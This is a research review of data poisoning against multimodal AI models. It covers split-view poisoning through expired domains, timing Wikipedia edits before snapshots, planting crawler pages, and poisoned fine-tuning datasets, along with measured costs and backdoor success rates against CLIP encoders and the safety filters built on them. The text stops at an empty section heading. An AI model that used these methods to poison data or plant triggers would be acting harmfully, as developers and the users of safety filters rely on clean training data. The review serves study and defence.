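# Poisoned image-caption data and the safety of multimodal AI models

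## What are image-caption pairs, and where does a model's safety depend on them?

An image-caption pair is a training example made of an image and a text that describes it or answers a question about it. AI models that recognise, describe or generate images learn from hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs, many of them from public websites that nobody vets. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Since anyone can put a captioned picture on the web, outsiders may be able to influence a model through its image-caption data even if they have no other access to it. Some safety measures also depend on image-text data, including the filters that block violent or sexual images and the training that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests.

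### From web page to dataset

Most web captions are alt-text, a short description in a page's code that browsers show when a picture fails to load and screen readers read aloud to blind users. Site owners often write it to attract search engines, and its quality varies widely. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and that 10.9% of those with alt-text had an uninformative one, such as the word "blank".

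Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, turned this material into what was then the largest public image-text dataset. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose snapshots each hold around 3 billion web pages. They extracted every image address with alt-text, detected the language, downloaded the picture, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP, an existing AI model, to score how well each picture matched its text. Removing the pairs with low scores cut about 90% of the original 50 billion and left 5.85 billion. Researchers later found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset. LAION, the organisation behind it, took it down in December 2023 and later released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, which *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image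 Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes.

LAION-5B is a URL-indexed dataset, as is its smaller predecessor, which *LAION-400M* (2021) introduced. Instead of the images themselves, it contains a table of their web addresses, captions, dimensions and CLIP scores, with an automatic estimate of whether each image is sexually explicit. Each user runs a program that visits the addresses and saves whatever the servers return. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons maintainers publish only addresses. A curator can instead save the content once and give every user the same files, as Wikipedia and Common Crawl do with their snapshots.

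In a URL-indexed dataset, the caption stays fixed while the picture can change. LAION's scores describe the pictures its software processed at collection time, and a user who downloads the dataset two years later may receive different ones. An attacker can exploit this by changing what a listed address serves after the maintainer has compiled the index, for instance by buying an expired web domain. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. Storing a copy of the pictures prevents this attack, but the copy keeps anything harmful that was online when it was made.

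### Contrastive training

CLIP, the model that scored LAION's pairs, is a contrastive model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs from the internet and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each convert their input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in a shared space. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

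A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text combinations, N of which are the real pairs. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other N² − N combinations. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step covered about a billion combinations.

Three pairs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a half-trained model produces the following similarities (the numbers are invented):

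| | "a dog on a beach" | "a stone bridge" | "a birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Photo of a bridge | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a cake | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the dog photo, the objective turns the top row into probabilities. It divides each similarity by a constant called the temperature (0.1 here; CLIP adjusts its own during training), takes the exponential, and divides by the total for the row:

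P(dog caption) = e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e²) = 20.1 / 30.2 ≈ 0.67

The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Here the loss is about 0.41. If training changes the row to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to about 0.01. The same calculation is repeated for each column, to match captions to photos, and the total loss is the average of the two directions.

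The training objective treats every pair as correct. If a dog photo comes with the caption "a birthday cake", training moves their embeddings closer together, just as it would for a correct pair. However, the person who planted the pair does not fully control the result. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the model can reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding and leaving the image's where it was.

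A finished contrastive model can sort images into categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell cats from dogs, a developer embeds the image and the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then checks which text embedding is closer to the image embedding. Developers also feed the image embedding into other systems, and CLIP and its successors affect safety through those systems.

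### How developers build a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually has three parts. The image encoder converts a picture into a series of embeddings, one for each small patch. A connecting layer, also called a projector or merger, translates these embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them with the user's question and generates an answer. The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a connecting layer of only 50 million.

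Training usually runs in stages. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists these as pretraining the image encoder, aligning the connecting layer with an existing language model, instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning. Most developers start from an encoder that someone else trained, so poisoned data in the encoder's original training set could affect their model even if they never used that data themselves.

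Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how one family of open models was trained. The developers started with an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, and an existing text model. During alignment, they trained only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and images) that included image-caption pairs. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, followed by two further stages for long documents and video. A vision-language model had replaced most of the raw alt-text in this data with captions based on both the image and the original web text, a step called recaptioning. The web text can therefore still influence the captions used in training.

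In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good answers. Safety training uses the same methods, with examples that teach the model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. It may be part of instruction tuning or come afterward, often using reinforcement learning or pairs of better and worse answers. The order of training is also less fixed than it was, and some developers now introduce images early in the language model's pretraining, which requires much more image-text data.

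### Where safety rests on image-text data

Safety can depend on image-caption pairs through the classifiers that online platforms use to screen uploads and image generators use to screen their own output. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five popular conventional classifiers, four of which take their image features from CLIP. One of the four is the filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to check for 20 sensitive concepts, such as nudity. Another is a simple classifier on top of CLIP, trained on part of LAION-400M. If poisoned pairs shift an image's position in CLIP's feature space, the output of such a classifier can change even though nobody has tampered with the classifier itself. *InGuard* (2026) still counts Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based filter among those widely deployed.

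Newer screening tools are small vision-language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and they differ in how exposed they are to web data. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's tool in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. They used a few approved image sources, including Wikimedia, and in-house annotators. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) draws on public safety datasets, including UnsafeBench, which took about half of its 10,000 images from LAION-5B. A false web caption would have had little effect on UnsafeBench, because Qu's team, which built it, labelled every image by hand. The developers of *Shieldstral* (2026) found much less safety data for images than for text. They assembled 4.5 million multimodal examples, compared with 45.2 million open-source text examples, and used another vision-language model to remove those with wrong labels.

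Refusals depend on image-text data because a picture can change what a request means. A request for help planning an event is harmless by itself but may be dangerous next to a photo of a riot. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, built a safety training set of 53,101 examples around this problem, including 10,115 pairs of examples in which the question is identical and only the image determines whether it is safe to answer. Some of the images come from DataComp, a web-crawled collection that the team searched with CLIP. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on the set raised its average score on eight safety benchmarks from 71.5 to 96.9. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that such training moves a model's internal representations of harmful requests toward those associated with refusal, while leaving those of harmless requests roughly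 where they were. The origin of the examples matters because a set of this size can substantially change what a model refuses.

Filters that clean later datasets also depend on earlier image-text data. LAION-5B's creators used CLIP to select its pairs, and two further classifiers built on CLIP embeddings flagged inappropriate images. DataComp's creators kept the 30% of their 12.8 billion candidate pairs that CLIP scored highest. Researchers then trained new CLIP-style models on the results. Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation had described any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope. Their audit, which studied ordinary errors and bias with no attacker involved, found that DataComp's filter for explicit material had let sexual images through. A poisoned filter's mistakes could carry over into every dataset it cleans and every model trained on those datasets.

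### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers measure them

Carlini and Terzis distinguish targeted poisoning from backdoors. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong result for one particular input, such as labelling one specific photo as a basketball. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears whenever the input contains a trigger, which may be a small patch in the corner of any picture, a particular image, a word or a visible object. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor.

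The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears, but the definition of a test case varies. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted those that gave the chosen photo the wrong label. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked a poisoned chat model harmful questions and counted the harmful answers, as judged by ChatGPT. A rate of 50% would mean that half the models mislabelled the photo in the first experiment, and that half the questions got harmful answers in the second. Either rate should be compared with that of an unpoisoned model, which also makes mistakes and sometimes answers harmful questions.

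The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set. Three hundred poisoned pairs among 3 million give a rate of 0.01%. The same rate would take about 40,000 pairs in LAION-400M but only five in a set the size of ContraSafe-VL, so the count is often a better guide to an attacker's effort.

Published poisoning rates also need checking. Tao and colleagues list 92 poisoned images in a training set of 9,198 as 0.01%, but the correct figure is 1%. Their smallest setting, a single image, is about 0.01% of the set, but they print 0.0001%. They appear to have added a percent sign to fractions without multiplying by 100. *ProjLens* (2026) divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, so its stated 10% is about 9% of the whole set.

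An attacker's options depend on which part of an example they control and at what stage it enters training. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker controls only the image, while the caption stays fixed in the index. Carlini and Terzis assume the attacker can write the caption too. *ImgTrojan* and *ProjLens* describe attackers who target fine-tuning by exploiting developers' reliance on shared datasets, web crawling and outside labelling firms.

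| Attacker | Controls | Does not control | Stage reached | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only attacker | The picture served at some addresses in a URL-indexed dataset; can pick addresses whose captions suit the attack | The captions, the list of addresses, the time of download | Contrastive training and other training on newly downloaded images | Carlini and colleagues |
| Image-and-caption attacker | Both halves of a new pair, for example on a public web page | Whether a crawler collects the pair and the filters keep it | Contrastive training and the pretraining of vision-language models | Carlini and Terzis |
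| Fine-tuning contributor | Complete examples (image, request and desired answer) in a dataset that a developer uses for fine-tuning | The model, the training code and the other examples | Instruction tuning and safety training | Tao and colleagues; *ProjLens* |

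## How does an outsider get a poisoned image into a training set, and what does it cost?

Of the methods researchers have priced, the cheapest is buying expired web domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in the similar dataset COYO-700M, for $60 a year. An attacker can also edit a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, publish pages for crawlers to find, or upload a dataset and hope that developers fine-tune on it. These methods differ in how much of a training example the attacker controls and how likely the example is to reach a model.

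### Buying expired domains

The holder of a domain name must keep paying to renew it. If the payments stop, anyone may register the name. The new holder decides what the server returns for every address under that name, including the addresses of pictures the old site hosted. For years, criminals have bought lapsed domains to spread malware, steal data and take over email addresses linked to those domains.

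Split-view poisoning applies the same method to a URL-indexed dataset. The attacker registers some of the expired domains on the public list and puts poisoned pictures at the listed addresses. The attacker needs no inside knowledge and does not have to guess when a download will happen, because the pictures stay in place as long as the domains remain registered. The maintainer's filters do not help, since they ran on the old pictures. The attack fails if the download program checks each file against a cryptographic hash made at collection time, but most datasets offered no such hash when Carlini and colleagues began their study.

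To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded names held by squatters, who tend to charge more. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added them up from the top until the total price reached $1,000. Because they checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, the true shares may be higher.

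The table below gives their results for four datasets. CC-3M (Conceptual Captions 3M) is an early, fairly small dataset. LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B. The fifth column is the size of each dataset multiplied by the share for sale.

| Dataset and release year | Pairs | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
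| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, because more of their domains have had time to lapse. Three collections of celebrity faces from 2010 to 2015 had between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images on expired domains. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had between 0.09% and 0.24%.

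A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired by the time they released it.

### What $60 buys

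The $60 figure uses prices that Google Domains, then a registrar, quoted in July 2023. LAION-400M has about 408 million pairs, so 0.01% of it is 40,800 images:

$60 / 40,800 images ≈ $0.0015, or about 0.15 cents per image per year

Larger purchases cost more per image, because an attacker would start with the domains that offer the most images for the money. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 204,000 images in LAION-400M, which raises the average price to about half a cent, but only 2,600 in CC-3M, at about 38 cents each. The paper also applies the $60 price for 0.01% to every dataset in the study, though according to the caption of its cost graph, this amount is only "often" enough.

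Attackers who buy an address can't control the caption, so someone who wants a model to associate a certain picture with the word "apple" has to find addresses for sale whose captions already mention apples. This narrows the choice and can raise the price.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could buy domains with enough suitable captions. For each of ten target words, they found 1,000 image-caption pairs on domains that were for sale, keeping the total price of the domains within $1,000. That is at most 10 cents per image, which is still cheap, though far more than 0.15 cents. For a second test, they found captions for explicit material by using the "unsafe" labels in LAION's own metadata, which are meant to help users avoid such material. They swapped the images only in their own copy of the dataset, and a model trained on that copy misjudged most of the chosen images.

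### How often people downloaded the datasets

A swapped picture reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker takes over the domain. Many users could have saved their copies years earlier, so Carlini and colleagues measured how many people were still downloading it.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets: the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server logged each image request and returned a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned file. The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from ordinary visitors and general web crawlers.

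To identify dataset downloads, the team treated each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) as one user and applied two tests. The user had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the user's requests to those domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For CC-3M, 64 of 2,401 IP addresses passed both tests. The published count is lower, at 29 or more downloads a month.

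Other evidence suggests that these were dataset downloads. About 77% of the traffic carried the browser label built into img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading images from such lists. Many users also requested the images in the same order as the dataset's index. That order is random, so they are unlikely to have matched it by accident.

The team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the period as six months in one place but says in another that the server ran for twelve, so the rate was between about 67 and 133 downloads a month across all ten datasets. For LAION-400M alone, at ten downloads a month, a $60 purchase would reach at least 120 full downloads in a year.

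These counts probably miss some users. Someone who spread a download over several IP addresses or took only part of a dataset could fail the tests. Partial downloads were common for the largest collections, which often serve as sources for smaller ones such as LAION-Aesthetics. But the logs do not identify the users or show whether they trained a model, so 800 downloads could have produced many fewer than 800 poisoned models.

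### Do developers still use public lists?

No later study appears to have repeated the domain search, the price check or the download count. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) still cites the $60 figure. More recent work does show that people still download images from public lists and that many of the links are dead.

Much of this evidence comes from CommonPool, the candidate image-caption pairs behind DataComp. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes it as a follow-up to LAION-5B that also takes its image URLs from Common Crawl and leaves users to download the images. The two collections overlap substantially, so an attacker who bought one lapsed domain could serve poisoned images to users of both.

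*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million (about 77%) of the 128 million images in a medium-sized version of CommonPool were still accessible. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download, still in progress in April 2026, that had tried 372 million of the 941 million addresses in a DataComp list and received a file from 76% of those tried.

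An attacker could not necessarily buy the domains that hosted the missing quarter, because links also die when a site deletes a picture or blocks automated downloads. In CC-3M, about 12% of the images had gone offline by 2023, but only about 1% had been on expired domains in August 2022. The share of these newer lists that an attacker could buy has probably grown with age, as it did for older datasets, but only a new domain search could confirm that.

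Some downloaders check for damaged files but not for changed pictures. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that needed 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another URL-indexed dataset. The project's software replaced dead links with others from the list and guarded against partial downloads and error pages saved as pictures. A complete but poisoned image from a domain's new owner would presumably pass these kinds of checks.

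It is less clear how much the largest developers rely on public lists. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much current image generators depend on LAION. A developer that crawls the web itself can save each picture at the same time as its caption and need not publish a list of addresses for an attacker to search. This largely removes the opportunity for split-view poisoning, but the developer may still collect pages that someone has planted.

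### Editing a page just before a snapshot

An attacker whose edit to a web page will last only a few minutes can still get it into a scheduled snapshot of the site by predicting when the curator will copy that page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They studied it on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. If the snapshot captures a bad edit before a volunteer reverts it, the edit stays in that copy.

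At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia started a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. The start time was public and the pace changed little from one snapshot to the next, which made it possible to predict when the copying would reach a given article:

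predicted time = start of the new snapshot + time the previous snapshot took to reach the article

If the previous snapshot reached an article nine hours after it started, the attacker would expect the next one to reach it after about nine hours too. Most of the team's predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Wikipedia does not publish the exact time it copies each article, which added roughly another half hour of uncertainty.

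An edit misses the snapshot if it comes too late, or if a volunteer undoes it too soon. The team made no edits of their own. They used 18 months of public edit history to estimate how quickly volunteers respond, and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They then calculated the share of malicious edits that a snapshot would capture by averaging this product over all articles:

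(1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody has undone it by then)

With the best choice of timing, an attacker who edited every article once would get an average of 6.5% of the edits, or about one in 15, into the snapshot. An attacker is unlikely to manage this across millions of articles, because Wikipedia can limit how fast people edit and block their IP addresses. The figure is more useful as the chance that each edit succeeds. About 65 of 1,000 edits would end up in the snapshot, assuming that Wikipedia did not step in.

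Some of the team's choices make 6.5% an underestimate. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the earliest moment at which Wikipedia could have copied the article, and they allowed only one attempt per article. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, which pushes the estimate up, though they thought an attacker could get close to that timing by studying more past snapshots.

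Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia that the team studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when they will be copied.

These estimates concern edits to articles in general, and the team did not test frontrunning on image-caption pairs. Frontrunning could affect such pairs because some URL-indexed datasets include many images from Wikipedia articles. An editor can also change a picture and its caption together, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do.

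Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught on the English Wikipedia from 50% to 90%. They reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged it.

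### Publishing pages for crawlers to find

An attacker can also put pictures on their own website and write the alt-text that serves as the captions. A crawler still has to find the page, and each pair has to pass the dataset's filters. A plainly false caption is more likely than a true one to fail a CLIP check like LAION's. Split-view poisoning avoids that check unless users repeat it after downloading the pictures.

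The best measurements of this method come from text. Opponents of AI have built websites that feed crawlers meaningless or false material, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether this material had reached Common Crawl. They identified eight such sites from Reddit posts. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 704 captures from three of them, containing 564 distinct documents.

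The developers of the tools that generate this material ran all three sites. Common Crawl had no record of the one site where someone else had installed one of the tools. Among the other sites whose material was not saved, one blocked AI crawlers and another displayed its text in a way that Common Crawl did not capture. A single missing site proves little, but an attacker cannot assume that a crawler will collect every new page.

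Documents that reach Common Crawl must then pass further filters. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public dataset for pretraining language models, for 36 planted pages that Common Crawl had captured in 2025. They found one of the 36 among more than 443 million documents. This fits their separate estimate that FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of pages from that site.

The survival rate depends heavily on the material and the filters. When the team ran deliberately false technical texts through three public filtering pipelines, one kept 0.1% of them, another 13.0% and the third 50.8%. The filters assessed features such as format and fluency, not whether the statements were true.

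Attackers can also post on websites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment would end up in a text dataset. They simulated the comments on saved pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. About 71.9% of the simulated comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters:

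0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, it would take about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which earlier research found was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Online adverts did not work as an alternative because the software did not extract their content.

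These rates do not transfer directly to images, because image datasets use different filters and many comment forms accept only text. But the rates do show how much a published list of addresses helps an attacker. For $60, an attacker could have secured 40,800 addresses in LAION-400M that every later user of the full dataset would try to download. Someone posting comments would have to make hundreds of attempts for each one that got through.

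### Uploading data for fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune models on datasets from public hubs, where other people can upload their own datasets. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how an attacker could add poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, an article on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) can cause coding agents to run malicious code.

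Someone who uploads a fine-tuning dataset for a vision-language model controls every part of each example. They do not need to buy domains, and most of the work is making a dataset that other people want to use. That work is hard to price because researchers do not appear to have measured how often developers adopt data from unknown contributors.

Some of the same Microsoft researchers have tested an attacker who also controls the training. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, fine-tuned open models on poisoned examples of coding work, as an attacker might before publishing the result on a hub. The backdoor worked in up to 96.2% of tests. The poisoned training also made the models worse at coding, so the team then used reinforcement learning to restore their ability. Some of the finished models outperformed the originals on standard benchmarks, which would give people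 a reason to download them. Someone who uploads only a dataset cannot choose the training method or repair the model afterwards, so the 96.2% figure is weak evidence of how often their attack would work.

An attacker can also skip the training data and tamper directly with a published model's weights. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do this to vision-language models for less than $30 per model. A real attacker would still have to get people to use the altered copy.

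## How few poisoned pairs corrupt an image-text model and the safety filters built on it?

Carlini and Terzis found in 2021 that three poisoned pairs among 3 million could make a contrastive model give a chosen image the wrong label in 40% of trials. A backdoor designed to work on any image required about 300 pairs and succeeded about 50% of the time. Later experiments reached higher rates, and one extended the method to a dataset of 400 million pairs with an attacker who controlled only the images. There is less evidence about safety filters. In the largest test, poisoning made a filter block harmless pictures. The opposite error, letting a harmful picture through, has so far been found only in smaller detectors that researchers trained on labelled data.

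### Why a few false captions matter

Attacks on ordinary image classifiers usually need far more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis put the average at about 1% of the training set for attacks that leave the labels correct. Those classifiers learn from curated collections such as ImageNet, whose labels people have reviewed, so a poisoned example has to look correctly labeled. An attacker can put a false caption in a web dataset because nobody reviews the captions.

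The training objective also gives a false pair more influence than a true one. In the three-pair example, the dog photo's true caption had a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. If an attacker pairs the photo with the cake caption instead, that caption has a probability of 0.24 and a loss of 1.41.

The effect on the photo's embedding follows from the formula for the loss. In the half of the objective that matches images to captions, each training step moves the embedding in this direction:

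t − (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + p₃t₃)

Here t is the embedding of the caption that came with the photo, t₁ to t₃ are the embeddings of all three captions in the batch, and p₁ to p₃ are their probabilities. The photo's own caption appears in both terms, so the net pull toward it is 1 minus its probability. The pull is 0.33 for the true caption and 0.76 for the false one. The pull of true pairs fades as the model learns them. A false pair conflicts with the rest of the data, so its pull stays strong until the model has memorised it. Carlini and Terzis expected contrastive models to memorise such pairs, because these models fit their training data much better than new data.

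The attacker needs the model to move the photo's embedding towards the caption's, but the model can also memorise the pair by moving only the caption's. To prevent this, Carlini and Terzis paired the same image with many different captions. To make the model classify a picture as a basketball, they searched the training set for captions containing the word "basketball" and paired the picture with those.

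Training now pulls the image toward every one of these captions. The pulls toward basketball add up because the captions share that subject, while the pulls toward details such as a dunk or a driveway partly cancel out. Moving the one image is an easier way to reduce the loss than moving the captions, because the text encoder would have to move each caption separately, and the honest pairs that mention basketballs hold those captions near real pictures of basketballs. Some of the captions fit badly, such as one about a hoop on the side of a house, but the attack still worked because most were suitable.

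Carlini and Terzis confirmed that they could also poison the text encoder, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP's pretraining that work through the captions. Safety filters mostly compare new images with fixed texts or categories, so errors on the image side affect them more.

### Three pairs among 3 million

Carlini and Terzis trained models from scratch with an open-source version of CLIP. They used the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures from the internet. For each test they picked a random image that was not in the training set and a random ImageNet category, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned copies of the image, each with a caption for that category. The attack succeeded if the trained model chose that category for the image over the other 999.

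With three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.0001% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. An unpoisoned model would almost never give an image a wrong label picked at random from 1,000. Training went through the data 30 times in batches of 1,024, or about 88,000 steps, and the three pairs appeared in at most 90 of them.

The 40% success rate comes from 32 trained models, or about 13 successes. With so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 57%. In the larger dataset, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on models trained with a small labelled set and many unlabelled images needed a poison rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher.

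None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The attack has a narrow use, however, because the attacker has to choose the picture before training begins and put copies of it into the dataset. It can make a model misjudge an existing photo, logo or poster, but not a picture taken later.

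### A backdoor from 300 pairs

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis used many different images instead of copies of one. They placed the same small patch, covering about half a percent of the picture, on each image and gave the images varied captions for the target category. The patch was the only visual feature all the poisoned images shared, so the model could reduce its loss by associating the patch with that category. To test the backdoor, they put the patch on new images and checked whether the model assigned them to the target category.

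The backdoor tests used poison rates of 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, or 15, 300 and 1,500 pairs. At 0.01%, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time. A backdoor takes about a hundred times as many pairs as the attack on a single image, probably because the model has to learn that the patch outweighs everything else in a picture.

These tests took close to 10,000 hours of processor time. A model can be poisoned for several target images at once, but Carlini and Terzis could plant only one backdoor in each model, so they needed 96 models, 32 for each of the three rates, at about 100 hours per model. To study backdoors with less computation, they introduced the backdoor z-score, a measure that needed only eight models per setting.

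The z-score compares how similar images are to one another with and without the patch. Two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model. When both carried the patch, the similarity rose to 0.78, which Carlini and Terzis describe as five standard deviations above normal. In words, the score is:

z = (average similarity of patched images − average similarity of ordinary images) / standard deviation of the similarity of ordinary images

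The formula they print divides by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This appears to be a slip. The difference between 0.78 and 0.1 is 0.68, and if that is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.14:

0.68 / 0.136 = 5

0.68 / 0.136² ≈ 37

The scores quoted in their text run from nearly zero to 5.9, which fits the first calculation and not the second.

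A high score means that the patch has drawn unrelated images together in the embedding space. Carlini and Terzis found that two images are much more likely to get the same label as their similarity rises, so they used the score as a proxy for the success rate. But the formula does not include the target category, so the score could in principle be high even if the classifier gives the patched images some other label. The score is more reliable for comparing settings, such as model or dataset sizes, than for predicting how often an attack will work.

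### Newer encoders and classifiers built on top of them

Many safety filters use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder, instead of matching images to texts. Carlini and Terzis noticed that a backdoor could change a model's zero-shot labels but fail against a linear probe on the same model. They did not explain why.

Newer work has found the same gap and a way to close it. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. In zero-shot classification, adding a plain patch to test images then made the model classify 97% of them as "banana", the target category. When the team trained a probe for ImageNet's categories on the same encoder, the patch worked on only 0.19% of images. Eleven of the twelve earlier attacks they compared succeeded less than 2% of the time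 against the probe. The other, an older version of their own method, succeeded 76% of the time.

Their new trigger succeeded on 99.99% of images in zero-shot classification and 87.43% with the probe. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.69% to 58.92%. The full method assumes an attacker who also controls the training, such as someone who publishes a poisoned encoder for others to use. Without the parts that require such control, the zero-shot rate was still 98.92%. Liang and colleagues also tested the same poisoned examples on a different CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, without their special training terms. The probe gave the attacker's answer 98.74% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the plain patch. Poisoned data alone can therefore carry a backdoor into a classifier that someone else later trains on clean examples, if the attacker designs the trigger carefully.

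These high rates come from fine-tuning. The poisoned pairs made up 30 times the 0.01% share that Carlini and Terzis used, and they came at the end of the model's training instead of being mixed in from the start. An attacker would need a developer to fine-tune CLIP on a fairly small dataset that the attacker had contributed to. The trigger was also less reliable in physical scenes than in edited files, succeeding 65% of the time.

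Other recent tests are smaller or assume the attacker has more access. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a 93.1% attack success rate on a CLIP model trained from scratch, but the training set had only 50,000 pairs, and the model classified just 16.2% of ordinary images correctly, too few for anyone to deploy it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) covers two larger encoders that developers use in chat models, CLIP ViT-L-336px and EVA ViT-G/14, but its attacker modifies the trained encoder directly, using 5,000 images. This is evidence that encoders of this size can hold a backdoor and pass it on to the chat model, but not that poisoned web data would create one. No published test appears to have trained SigLIP-2, the encoder that Qwen3-VL's developers started from, on poisoned data.

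### LAION-400M with the captions out of reach

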